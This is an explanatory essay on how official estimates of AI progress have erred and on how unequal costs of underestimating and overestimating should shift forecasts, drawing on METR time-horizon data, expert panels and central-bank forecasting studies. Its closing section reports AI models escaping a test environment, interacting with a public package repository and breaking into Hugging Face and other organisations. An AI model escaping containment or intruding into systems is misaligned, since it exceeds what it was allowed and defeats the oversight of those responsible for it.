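# The Unequal Costs of Underestimating and Overestimating AI Progress

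## What official estimates of AI progress are, and how forecasts have erred so far

Governments' plans for artificial intelligence depend on judgments about how capable AI systems will become and how soon. An official estimate is an assessment of present or future AI capability by a government, an intelligence service or a body that governments have mandated. An underestimate puts capability below its actual level, either at present or by the forecast date, and an overestimate puts it above. A ministry that underestimates AI progress may have no rules, staff or defences ready when the systems arrive, while one that overestimates it may have spent money preparing for systems that never came.

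### Who makes official estimates, and what rests on them

The most prominent official estimate is a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI that governments commissioned at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England. Its second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026 and drew on more than 100 experts. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members to the panel that advised the writers, who had full discretion over the content and recommend no policies. Other official bodies test what current systems can do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, lists Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation among the organisations that do this. Intelligence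 services also make estimates, but mostly in secret, so outsiders cannot check how accurate they are.

A document can influence decisions without making recommendations. A legislature that writes a rule for AI models has to judge what models will be able to do when the rule takes effect, perhaps years later. Treasuries face the same problem when they set research budgets, as do testing agencies when they hire. Sarma and colleagues want US agencies to plan for very fast AI progress the way defence staffs plan for a crisis over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is.

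### Capability, use and economic effect

"AI progress" can mean at least three things: what systems can do, how widely people use them, and how that use affects the economy. Sarma and colleagues distinguish these as capability, deployment and societal transformation, and say forecasters disagree partly because they are answering different questions. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, for example, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, but the median for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines, was 2116.

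The lag between capability and use varies widely by sector. Software developers took up AI coding assistants within one to four years of release, according to Bengio and colleagues, whereas a diagnostic system that matches doctors in a research setting often needs another three to five years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and training. Economic effects come later still. When Bengio and colleagues wrote, they saw no effect on overall employment, but they did see signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in some exposed occupations, such as writing. An estimator can therefore be badly wrong about capability and still be right about jobs, and much of the recent record seems to fit this pattern.

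### Point estimates, distributions and the time horizon

Comparing AI capability with an estimate requires a scale. The most widely used is the time horizon, which the testing organisation METR developed. It is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering. A system with a 50% time horizon of five hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a human engineer five hours. Its 80% horizon is shorter because the system is more reliable on shorter tasks, so a time horizon means little without its success rate.

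An estimate on this scale may be a single number, called a point estimate, or a probability distribution, which assigns a chance to each range of outcomes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an example of a distribution. In mid-January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, now a researcher at METR, forecast the longest 50% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, her 20th percentile about 15 hours and her 80th about 40. A percentile, or more generally a quantile, is the value that the outcome has a stated probability of staying below, so Cotra saw a one in five chance of a horizon above 40 hours. A defence planner who heard only the median would not know about that chance, which may be the part that matters for their work.

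The best model in January had a horizon of about five hours. By early March, METR had estimated a horizon of about twelve hours for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra already called the forecast, which had ten months still to run, much too conservative. METR has few very long tasks, so its estimates are less precise at long horizons, where governments would most like precision. The 95% confidence interval for the twelve-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

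Officials often have to use a distribution to decide whether to issue a warning. This makes two more kinds of error possible, misses (events that came without a warning) and false alarms (warnings that no event followed). How many of each an agency makes depends on its accuracy and on how readily it warns. Using Cotra's distribution, an agency that warns at a one-in-five chance would have warned that 40-hour systems could arrive by December, while one that waits for even odds would not have. A single false alarm doesn't show that the probability behind it was wrong, since an event with a one-in-five chance should fail to occur four times in five.

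### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues build their assessment around what they call the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act early risk entrenching measures that are ineffective or harmful. Those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

The dilemma concerns when to act, and policymakers can face it even with a perfectly accurate forecast of capability. But Bengio and colleagues describe two related "pitfalls" that do concern estimates. Policymakers may underestimate capabilities that emerge rapidly, or they may overreact to technical advances that never translate into practical applications. The first is a mistake about what systems can do, but policymakers can make the second even when they understand the technical advance correctly, if they misjudge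 its use. So an agency could make both mistakes at once, by expecting too little of the systems and too much of their adoption.

Bengio and colleagues plan for several futures. They reproduce four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and call all four plausible. In the slowest, progress stalls and AI systems still need close human support for long or complex tasks. In the fastest, AI systems match or surpass people across cognitive work.

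### The record since 2024

Whether estimates tend to be too low or too high is partly an empirical question, and by late 2026 enough forecasts had come due to allow a first count. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared eighteen months of progress with what superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events), AI researchers, company leaders and Todd himself had expected. Many of the forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues set up with 339 experts to collect precise predictions every month, and which they describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The panel's organisers have published their own comparisons through the Forecasting Research Institute, on programming in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future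 of AI Research* and on time horizons in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results for a separate group of 421 people, recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter, who made predictions for the end of 2025.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | Experts: 55% by 2027, 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 | Bengio and colleagues; Todd |
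| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming tasks | Median expert: 14% in 2026, 33% by end of 2030 | At least 33% around the end of 2025 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | Median researcher: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026, not yet formally validated | Todd |
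| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 | Todd |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% | Todd |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contest tasks), end of 2025 | Median: 62% | 82% | Epoch AI |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software), end of 2025 | Median: 88% | 80.9% | Epoch AI |
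| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | Median: $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Epoch AI |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem, end of 2025 | Median: 2% | About 0.6% | Epoch AI |

Forecasts about mathematics had the largest errors. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers with papers at leading conferences, the median forecast was that AI would take about three decades to solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd, who had been more bullish than most, had given a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027. He attributes the underestimate partly to an assumption that hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath,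 might be a poor guide to original discovery.

The programming result looks as dramatic but deserves more caution. Experts expected a score of 33% at the end of 2030, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached it just after the survey closed. Todd gives a higher figure, 53%, for the end of 2025. But a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out that the set held only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. By that count, GPT-5.2 added two problems to those that at least one model had already solved. The forecast was still far too low, though part of the miss is due to the small size of the test.

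The panel's forecasts of time horizons were nearly out of date while the survey was still open. When it opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was an hour and a half. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that METR published a figure of just over three hours on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. That was slightly below the experts' median forecast for December, with more than seven months to go. Todd had predicted six hours, which looked about right in October.

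According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. The LEAP figures are mostly consistent with this, except on time horizons, where superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks at 80% success by 2028 and experts only by 2030.

Todd's forecasts were too low for two reasons. In early 2025, Todd explains, nobody could tell whether the faster pace that had begun in 2024 would last or fall back to the older trend. Todd's forecasts often fell between the two, but the faster pace continued. Todd also misjudged how scores grow. If a system's score doubles from 2% to 4% in some period, the comparable next step is from 10% to 20%, but Todd had been expecting something closer to 12%. After correcting both mistakes at the end of 2025, Todd forecast more accurately.

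### What forecasters did not underestimate

Company leaders have instead slightly overestimated the pace of progress. When they promised something within six months, Todd reckons, a reader would have done well to expect it in six to eighteen. The scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI systems automate AI research during 2027, also predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was roughly 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue. Its leading company has annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

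Most forecasters also expected little effect on GDP and employment by now, and they were right. Public concern about technology rose much less than Epoch AI's respondents had predicted. Those respondents were mostly junior AI professionals, and half of them expected machines to be better and cheaper than human workers at every task by 2030. They therefore seemed the group most likely to overestimate progress, but they did well on benchmarks. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which their forecast was clearly too high.

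Respondents badly underestimated revenue, partly because the survey gave them an outdated baseline of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that a current figure would have been about $6.4 billion, and that even if it had tripled in a year, in line with the higher growth rates respondents had in mind, it would have reached only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew nearly fivefold. Because customers do not pay for test scores, this error counts against the view that the underestimates are an artefact of benchmarks.

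### Earlier contests

Forecasters also underestimated benchmark progress before 2024. Open Philanthropy published an analysis of a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, which offered prize money for accuracy, and found that benchmark progress exceeded the forecasts. In 2022, a larger contest brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast threats to humanity, including AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions to resolve. Across three language-model benchmarks and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists gave them 24.6%. Superforecasters gave the Olympiad gold, which AI systems achieved in July 2025, a probability of 2.3%.

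These numbers are weaker evidence against the forecasters than they seem, because the same advance in language models drove all four outcomes, and a forecaster who missed that advance would get all four wrong. The participants overestimated progress in clean energy, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Their median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air in 2024 was at least thirty times the actual amount. Individual participants were also no more accurate than a simple rule that extends the current trend.

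Experts don't always underestimate AI progress. In an older survey, from 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, from writing high school essays to folding laundry. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the predictions six years later and judged that the researchers had got the pace "just right". The underestimates came when progress sped up and forecasters expected the old pace, or something between the old pace and the new one.

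### From forecasters to governments

The forecasters in these contests were not issuing official estimates, which are harder to score. The four OECD scenarios have no probabilities attached, and they range so widely, from stagnation to human-level performance, that almost any outcome would fit one of them. Governments repeat this range. In *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), a web page updated in June 2026, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources says that by 2030 progress could slow, continue or accelerate dramatically. An agency that rules nothing out cannot be shown to have underestimated progress, but it also gives a budget office no basis for deciding how much to set aside.

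When official documents give numbers, they take them from the same sources and repeat their errors. The FrontierMath forecast in the first row of the table comes from work by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Bengio and colleagues cited in February 2026. AI passed the forecast's 2030 figure within eight months. Bengio and colleagues also reported that systems could complete half-hour software tasks with 80% success, and that this length had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, it would reach three hours after about eighteen months, in the spring of 2027. METR measured three hours in May 2026, about a year earlier. Bengio and colleagues had presented the trend conditionally, with caveats about messy real-world work, but these two checkable numbers in the leading official assessment were both too low.

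The caveats about real-world work have since gained support. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses figures that OpenAI and Google have released on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed in its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. If that is right, an agency could underestimate next year's test scores and still overestimate what the systems will do in an office or a laboratory. The benchmark record is evidence only about benchmarks, and the revenue record shows that use also grew faster than expected. Neither measures how far governments have misjudged the capabilities that worry them most, such as help with weapons or attacks on infrastructure. There is a little direct evidence on weapons. Epoch AI's respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise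 its own risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats to "high" in 2025, and OpenAI did. But that is a single event, and events with a 30% chance should happen fairly often.

Official estimates suffer from delay, which monthly panels largely avoid. Bengio and colleagues considered evidence from before December 2025, published their report in February 2026, and will have readers until the next edition. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) quotes members of the team behind the series as saying that the field moves "far too fast for a single annual report". If time horizons double every seven months, a figure that was exactly right a year ago is now too low by a factor of more than three, and faster doubling widens the gap. An agency that raised its published figure to allow for this delay would be correcting it for accuracy, but raising it further because a low figure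 does more harm than a high one would be deliberate bias.

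## How unequal costs change the best estimate

An agency that shifts its published estimate because one kind of error does more harm than the other has to decide how far to shift it. Economists have worked on this problem since the 1960s. They use a loss function, a rule that assigns a number to the harm each possible error would do. The agency uses its probability distribution for the outcome to calculate the average loss for each estimate it could publish, then picks the estimate with the lowest. Two agencies with identical beliefs about AI can therefore publish different estimates if their errors do different amounts of harm.

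### Mean, median and quantile

The most common choice is squared loss, under which the loss from a two-unit error is four times the loss from a one-unit error, in either direction. If Y is the outcome and q is the published estimate, the average squared error equals the variance of Y plus the squared distance between q and the mean of Y. The agency cannot change the variance, so its best estimate is the mean.

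If the cost instead grows in proportion to the error (absolute loss), the best estimate is the median. When q is below the median, Y is more likely to fall above q than below it, so raising q slightly reduces the error more often than it increases it. This stops being true once q reaches the median.

Unequal costs need only a small change to that argument. Let each unit of underestimate cost c_u and each unit of overestimate cost c_o, and raise q by one small unit. If Y turns out above q, the agency saves c_u. If Y turns out below q, it pays an extra c_o. The average cost stops falling when the expected saving equals the expected extra payment:

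c_u × P(Y > q) = c_o × P(Y < q)

The two probabilities add up to one, which gives

P(Y < q) = c_u / (c_u + c_o)

Suppose the cost of an error is proportional to its size. To find the best estimate, divide the cost per unit of underestimation by the sum of the unit costs for both kinds of error, and take the quantile at that fraction. If underestimating costs four times as much as overestimating, the fraction is 4/5 and the agency should publish its 80th percentile. Only the cost ratio matters, so the agency doesn't have to estimate either cost on its own. Clive Granger used this loss function in 1969. *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* (Christoffersen and Diebold, 1997) derives the rule and notes that it works for a distribution of any shape.

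### An illustration: a forecast of 40 hours

Suppose an agency has to forecast the longest 50% time horizon that any AI system will have in two years. In this invented example, the agency's median is 40 hours and its distribution is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the horizon is normally distributed. The standard deviation of that logarithm is 0.8, so the agency sees roughly a two in three chance of a horizon between 18 and 89 hours. This much uncertainty is realistic, because the percentiles in Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026, made about a year ahead, imply a log standard deviation of about 0.6. Over two years, this would grow to about 0.85 if the second year's surprise were as large as the first's and independent of it.

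| Cost ratio | Best estimate | Log standard deviation 0.8 | Log standard deviation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 (overestimating costs more) | 20th percentile | 20 hours | 31 hours |
| 1 | Median | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 4 | 80th percentile | 78 hours | 51 hours |
| 9 | 90th percentile | 112 hours | 59 hours |
| 99 | 99th percentile | 257 hours | 80 hours |

The correct shift in the estimate grows with both uncertainty and the cost ratio. A ratio of 99 with the narrow distribution gives about the same estimate as a ratio of 4 with the wide one. An agency that knew the exact cost ratio but misjudged its own uncertainty could still publish an estimate that was far off.

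The wider distribution is lognormal, and its long upper tail pulls the mean up to 55 hours. An agency that minimised squared error would publish 55, even though squared error penalises overestimates and underestimates equally. Under linear costs, a cost ratio of about 1.9 would justify the same number. If an agency doesn't say whether its "best estimate" is the mean or the median, readers can't tell which of two numbers 15 hours apart it has reported, even before unequal costs are considered.

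If an hour of underestimate costs 4 times as much as an hour of overestimate, publishing the 80th percentile of the wide distribution instead of the median lowers the average cost from 102 to 78, in units of one hour of overestimate. If the agency wrongly believed the ratio was 9 and published 112 hours, its average cost would be 87, still well below the cost of publishing the median. A rough idea of the ratio therefore captures much of the benefit, at least for moderate ratios. The same can't be said of very high ratios, because the best estimate then depends on the 99th percentile or beyond, where forecasters have almost no record to check.

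### Costs that grow faster than the error

Linear costs assume that the fortieth hour of an underestimate does as much harm as the first. That may be wrong if a small underestimate leaves a defence slightly late and a large one leaves no defence at all. Hal Varian introduced a loss function for such cases in a 1974 study of real estate assessment. Economists call it LINEX, for linear-exponential:

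cost = b × [exp(a(Y − q)) − a(Y − q) − 1]

When a is positive, the cost rises roughly exponentially with the size of an underestimate and roughly linearly with the size of an overestimate. A larger a increases this asymmetry, while b only sets the scale.

Suppose that Y is normal with mean μ and variance σ². The average of exp(a(Y − q)) is then exp(a(μ − q) + a²σ²/2). The average cost is lowest where this quantity equals one, so its exponent must be zero, and

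q = μ + aσ²/2

When the outcome is normally distributed, the shift in the best estimate is proportional to the variance under LINEX costs and to the standard deviation under linear costs. Doubling the standard deviation therefore quadruples the shift under LINEX but only doubles it in the linear case.

In the 40-hour example, the logarithm of the horizon is normally distributed, so the formula applies to the logarithm. (Applied to the hours themselves, LINEX would give an infinite average cost whatever the agency published, because the lognormal's upper tail thins out too slowly to offset the exponential.) With a = 2, underestimating by a factor of two costs about 2.5 times as much as overestimating by a factor of two, and for a factor of four the ratio is about 6.7. The best estimate is 76 hours with the wide distribution and 44 with the narrow one. A linear ratio of 4 gives a similar estimate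 for the wide distribution but a much higher one for the narrow distribution, because most of the LINEX penalty falls on large errors, which are rare under the narrow distribution.

Granger showed in 1969 that, for normal outcomes with constant variance, the best forecast is the mean plus a constant. Christoffersen and Diebold show that when the variance changes, a forecaster who keeps adding the shift suited to average variance can do worse, when variance is low, than one who never shifts. The 40-hour agency could make this mistake. A linear cost ratio of 4 nearly doubles its estimate, from 40 hours to 78. If the log standard deviation later fell to 0.3 and the agency went on doubling, its average cost would be 37, against 27 for the plain median and 20 for the correct shift to 51 hours. Using a single rule for all dates, such as "add half", causes the same problem, because forecasts for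 next year are usually less uncertain than forecasts for 2030 and need a smaller shift.

The agency also has to get its uncertainty right, and the usual way of grading forecasters may not help. Forecasters are graded with scoring rules, which compare a whole probability distribution with what happened. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, prove that many standard rules penalise errors unequally. The popular continuous ranked probability score gives a better score to a forecaster who halves the true spread than to one who doubles it. The logarithmic score does the reverse for normal distributions. An agency that picked its forecasters by the first score would tend to get distributions that were too narrow. In the example, halving the log standard deviation to 0.4 cuts the 80th percentile from 78 hours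 to 56.

### When to warn

A warning is a yes-or-no decision, and the rule for it is even simpler. Let p be the probability of the event, c_u the cost of a miss and c_o the cost of a false alarm. Staying silent costs p × c_u on average, and warning costs (1 − p) × c_o. Warning is cheaper when

p > c_o / (c_u + c_o)

With a cost ratio of 4, the agency should warn whenever the probability exceeds 20%, and with a ratio of 9, whenever it exceeds 10%. This is the quantile rule in another form. With a ratio of 4, the agency publishes an estimate of 78 hours and gives a longer horizon a probability of exactly 20%, so it would warn of any horizon up to 78 hours and none beyond that. To justify a warning about 160-hour tasks, or four working weeks, a miss would have to cost more than 23 times as much as a false alarm, because the agency gives such a horizon a probability of about 4%.

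The cost of a miss is easy to overstate, because it should include only harm that preparation could have prevented. Suppose that preparing costs K whether or not the event occurs, and prevents harm worth B if it does. The agency should warn when p × B exceeds K, that is, when p exceeds K/B. In the earlier notation, a false alarm costs K and a miss costs B − K, which gives the same threshold. Even a catastrophic event may not justify a warning at low probability if the government has no useful way to respond.

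Low thresholds make false alarms common, even when the agency's probabilities are correct. The formula does not count the harm if those false alarms make people less likely to act on later warnings.

### Inferring costs from past errors

An analyst can also use the quantile rule in reverse, to estimate from a record of forecasts and outcomes what cost ratio would make the forecaster's errors sensible. *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss* (Elliott, Timmermann and Komunjer, 2005) develops a statistical method for doing this.

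With linear costs, the analyst first counts the forecasts that turned out too high. A forecaster with a ratio of 4, for whom an underestimate costs four times as much as an overestimate of the same size, publishes the 80th percentile, so about 80 of every 100 forecasts should be too high. An analyst who finds 80 such forecasts in 100 infers a ratio of 4. The method also covers squared costs with a different weight for each direction, but the analyst then adds up the sizes of the errors and uses the share that comes from overestimates instead of the count.

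Almost any average bias fits some cost ratio, so this step alone cannot show that the forecaster was rational. The second step tests whether the forecaster made full use of the information available at the time. If so, that information should not predict the errors once the analyst weights them by their estimated costs. If last quarter's error predicts this quarter's weighted error, for example, the forecaster failed to use that information, and unequal costs do not explain the mistake. The result depends on which pieces of information the analyst tests. Lee and Wang (2025), in *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality with Many Moments*, point out that six candidate pieces of information allow 63 different selections, and that a bad selection distorts the estimated cost ratio.

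Older tests of whether forecasters are rational assumed equal costs. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, found that such tests can hardly distinguish an irrational forecaster from a rational one whose costs are even slightly unequal.

*Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive* (Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting, 2019) argues that forecasts and outcomes alone cannot identify a forecaster's loss function, because many different loss functions lead to the same forecast. For instance, squared loss and a whole family of other loss functions all lead to the mean. At most, the analyst can learn which feature of the distribution the forecaster reported, such as the 80th percentile.

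Even then, the inferred ratio depends on the type of loss the analyst assumes. If nine forecasts are too high by one hour each and a tenth is too low by nine hours, the inferred ratio under linear loss is 9, because nine forecasts were too high and one was too low. Under squared loss the ratio is 1, because the overestimates total nine hours and the underestimate is also nine hours.

### Inflation and budget forecasts

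The staff of the US Federal Reserve forecast inflation before each meeting of the committee that sets interest rates. *Bias in Federal Reserve inflation forecasts* (Capistrán, 2008) found that these forecasts were too low on average from late 1968 until Paul Volcker became chairman in 1979, and too high from then until 1998. A working paper of the same title (Capistrán Carmona, 2005) puts the later bias at about half a percentage point, so a forecast of 3% would typically precede inflation of 2.5%. An earlier, influential study had called the forecasts unbiased, but it covered 1965 to 1991, when the underestimates and overestimates roughly cancelled out.

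Capistrán Carmona then applied the method of Elliott and colleagues, with squared costs. For the period since Volcker, the weight on underestimates was 0.80 out of 1, which makes an underestimate about four times as costly as an overestimate of the same size. For the earlier period, the weight was 0.25, which makes an underestimate about a third as costly. With these weights, the tests no longer found that the staff had wasted information. The interpretation is that the Fed under Volcker and his successor, Alan Greenspan, feared high inflation more than low inflation, and that the earlier Fed had the opposite priority.

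The ratio of four is imprecise. The weight of 0.80 behind it comes from 76 quarters of data and has a standard error of 0.05. Two standard errors either way give weights from 0.70 to 0.90, or ratios from 2.3 to 9. The earlier estimate comes from only 41 observations, and Capistrán Carmona says it is likely to be severely biased.

If unequal costs cause a bias, the bias should grow when the outcome is harder to predict, as it does in the 40-hour example. Capistrán Carmona tested this using disagreement among private forecasters as a measure of uncertainty. The Fed's overestimates were related to disagreement at every forecast distance, and the strength of this relation a year ahead implied a cost ratio between three and four. This is weak independent support because the regression had no constant term, so a steady overestimate unrelated to uncertainty could also have produced a strong coefficient.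 Timmermann and Capistrán (2006), in *Disagreement and Biases in Inflation Expectations*, use the same mechanism to explain why forecasters in surveys disagree more when inflation is high and variable.

Private forecasters seem to weigh overestimates and underestimates more equally, at least for some quantities. Lee and Wang studied a long-running survey of US professional forecasters and estimated weights close to 0.5 for economic output and prices. For consumption and investment, the weights were clearly unequal, and forecasters treated overestimates as the worse error.

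The evidence from budget forecasts is more mixed. Artis and Marcellino (2001), in *Fiscal forecasting*, compared forecasts of government deficits in the G7 countries by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the OECD and the European Commission, and found support for unequal costs in only some countries. Iacopini, Ravazzolo and Rossini (2020), in *Proper scoring rules for evaluating asymmetry in density forecasting*, summarise the study as finding that the IMF and OECD forecasts leaned towards overprediction or underprediction. Chatagny and Siliverstovs (2013) applied the newer method to tax revenue forecasts by 26 Swiss cantons between 1944 and 2010, and found unequal costs in most of them.

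The IMF and OECD results are harder to interpret than the Fed's because the bias varies between countries. An institution with a single cost ratio would bias its forecasts in the same direction for every country. Perhaps an unexpected deficit does more harm in a heavily indebted country, and the IMF takes this into account. But if an analyst can assume a different ratio for each country, unequal costs can explain almost any pattern of bias. The explanation would need outside evidence about the costs to be convincing.

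An inferred ratio also describes the forecaster's costs, which may differ from the public's. Capistrán Carmona quotes Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the Fed, who recalled that a central bank faces more political criticism for raising interest rates early to prevent inflation than for cutting them early to prevent unemployment. A forecaster who wants to avoid that criticism has a reason to underestimate inflation, regardless of how much inflation harms the public.

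### Forecasts that change policy

These inferences all assume that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. *Forecasting with Feedback* (Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu, 2026) drops this assumption and shows that a forecaster with squared loss, which penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, may still do best to publish a biased forecast.

In this model, a forecaster knows where inflation, say, would go if policy didn't change. A policymaker reads the forecast and acts to bring inflation closer to a target. The forecaster knows how strongly the policymaker reacts on average, but not how strongly they will react this time. A forecast further from the target provokes a larger reaction, and because the strength of that reaction is uncertain, inflation becomes harder to predict. The forecaster can reduce this uncertainty by moving the forecast a little towards the target. This introduces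 a small bias, but small biases add very little to squared loss, so some movement is always worthwhile.

Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu derive the size of the bias for a policymaker who understands what the forecaster is doing. Let τ be the standard deviation of the policymaker's strength of reaction, where a strength of 1 closes the whole gap to the target. The outcome then exceeds the forecast, on average, by

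½ × (1 − √(1 − 4τ²)) × (outcome without policy − target)

The formula holds for τ up to one half. Suppose inflation would be 6% without action, the target is 2%, τ is 0.4, and the policymaker closes half the gap on average. Expected inflation is then 4%, but the forecaster publishes 3.2%. This bias remains even though the policymaker can work out the true state of the economy from the published forecast. If τ is zero, the bias disappears because the forecaster can anticipate the reaction exactly and publish 4%.

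A constant cost ratio pushes every forecast in the same direction, whereas feedback pushes forecasts towards the target, making them too low when the outcome is heading above it and too high when it is heading below. *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* (Seong and Lee, 2025) found the second pattern in forecasts for 1999 to 2024. The bank's inflation forecasts one and three quarters ahead tended to be too high when inflation was below target and too low when it was above. Its growth and unemployment forecasts showed no similar bias. Correcting the inflation forecasts for past errors made them more accurate. This is consistent with the feedback model, because policymakers do not react to a correction that an outsider calculates years later. But a central bank might also forecast too close to its target because it has too much faith in its own policy, and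 the pattern alone cannot rule that out.

For the Fed, the two explanations compete. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu show that the bias in the staff's inflation forecasts changed sign over the decades, which their model can produce without any change in the Fed's preferences. They do not present feedback as the only cause. Feedback explains the 1970s well, when inflation was high and the forecasts were too low. In the early 1980s, inflation was still high, so feedback alone should have kept the forecasts too low, but the staff overestimated inflation. A new chairman's fear of inflation explains that episode better.

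Official estimates of AI progress could also affect the progress they predict. If a government responded to a forecast of rapid progress by restricting chips or licensing large training runs, it might slow progress by an amount that the forecasters could not foresee. An agency that cared only about accuracy would then have a reason to publish a figure below its true expectation. If the government only hired more testers in response, the estimate would have little effect on capability and the agency would have no such reason. The expert panels that underestimated AI progress after 2024 probably had too little influence on policy for this feedback to explain their errors. The errors also don't show that the panels thought overestimating was worse, since the unexpected acceleration alone could have caused them. The international assessment of AI has had two editions, which provide much less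 evidence than the 76 quarters of forecasts in the Fed study.

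## What underestimating AI progress costs

The formulas for unequal costs assume the harm of an underestimate is already known. To measure it, an analyst must find damage that better preparation would have prevented and show that a higher estimate would have led someone to prepare. The second is harder, because a government that expects rapid progress may still lack the money or the will to act. Several events in 2026 caught authorities unprepared, but they differ in how much an underestimate of AI progress was to blame.

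### Lost warning time

An underestimate uses up warning time, the interval between a usable warning and the arrival of the capability. If the length of task that AI systems can complete doubles every d months, the time left until it reaches a target is

T = d × log₂(target / current)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still to come. METR measured an 80% time horizon of about three hours in May 2026. A horizon of 192 hours, nearly five working weeks, would be 64 times as long, or six doublings away. Six doublings take 42 months at seven months per doubling, the figure in the international assessment of February 2026. In July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up, cited a doubling time of four to seven months for certain software tasks. At four months per doubling, six doublings take 24 months.

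Suppose a regulator needs 30 months to hire testers and obtain legal powers. If it plans on 7 months per doubling, it thinks it can wait a year before starting. If the true figure is 4 months, it is already 6 months late, and waiting a year makes it 18 months late. A correct estimate would have prevented 12 months of that delay, but only an earlier start could have prevented the other 6.

Working faster would not by itself have shortened the delay. A regulator that plans to be ready just in time is late by the number of doublings multiplied by the error in the doubling time, which here is six times three months, or 18 months. A regulator that needed only 10 months to prepare would have waited 32 months before starting and still been 18 months late, though it could have recovered sooner once it noticed the mistake.

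Noticing the faster pace also takes time. After six months, the horizon would have grown 2.8-fold at the faster pace and 1.8-fold at the slower one, a small difference next to the uncertainty in METR's estimate for a single model. A regulator would need results from several models to tell the two rates apart, and if it relied on an annual report, it might not see those results until the year was over.

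Errors about the current level usually matter less than errors about the pace, because overstating today's horizon by a factor of two moves the arrival date by only one doubling time. Very large errors can matter more. If the 33-fold gap Naam found between benchmark-based horizons and OpenAI's internal work persists, and the regulator cares about what systems do in real offices, the target is about five doublings further away. Even at four months per doubling, it would be 44 months away, and the regulator that waited a year would be ready two months early. There may be much less time to prepare for attacks on computer systems, since AI agents broke into several real organisations in 2026.

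Those break-ins began before the European Union could enforce its rules for the most powerful AI models. The EU's AI Act requires the developers of these models to assess and reduce the risks they pose, but the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the developers, gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026. That May, OpenAI models had escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public repository of software packages. OpenAI did not file the incident report that the Act required, as Soares reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026). In July, the company disclosed that its models had also broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

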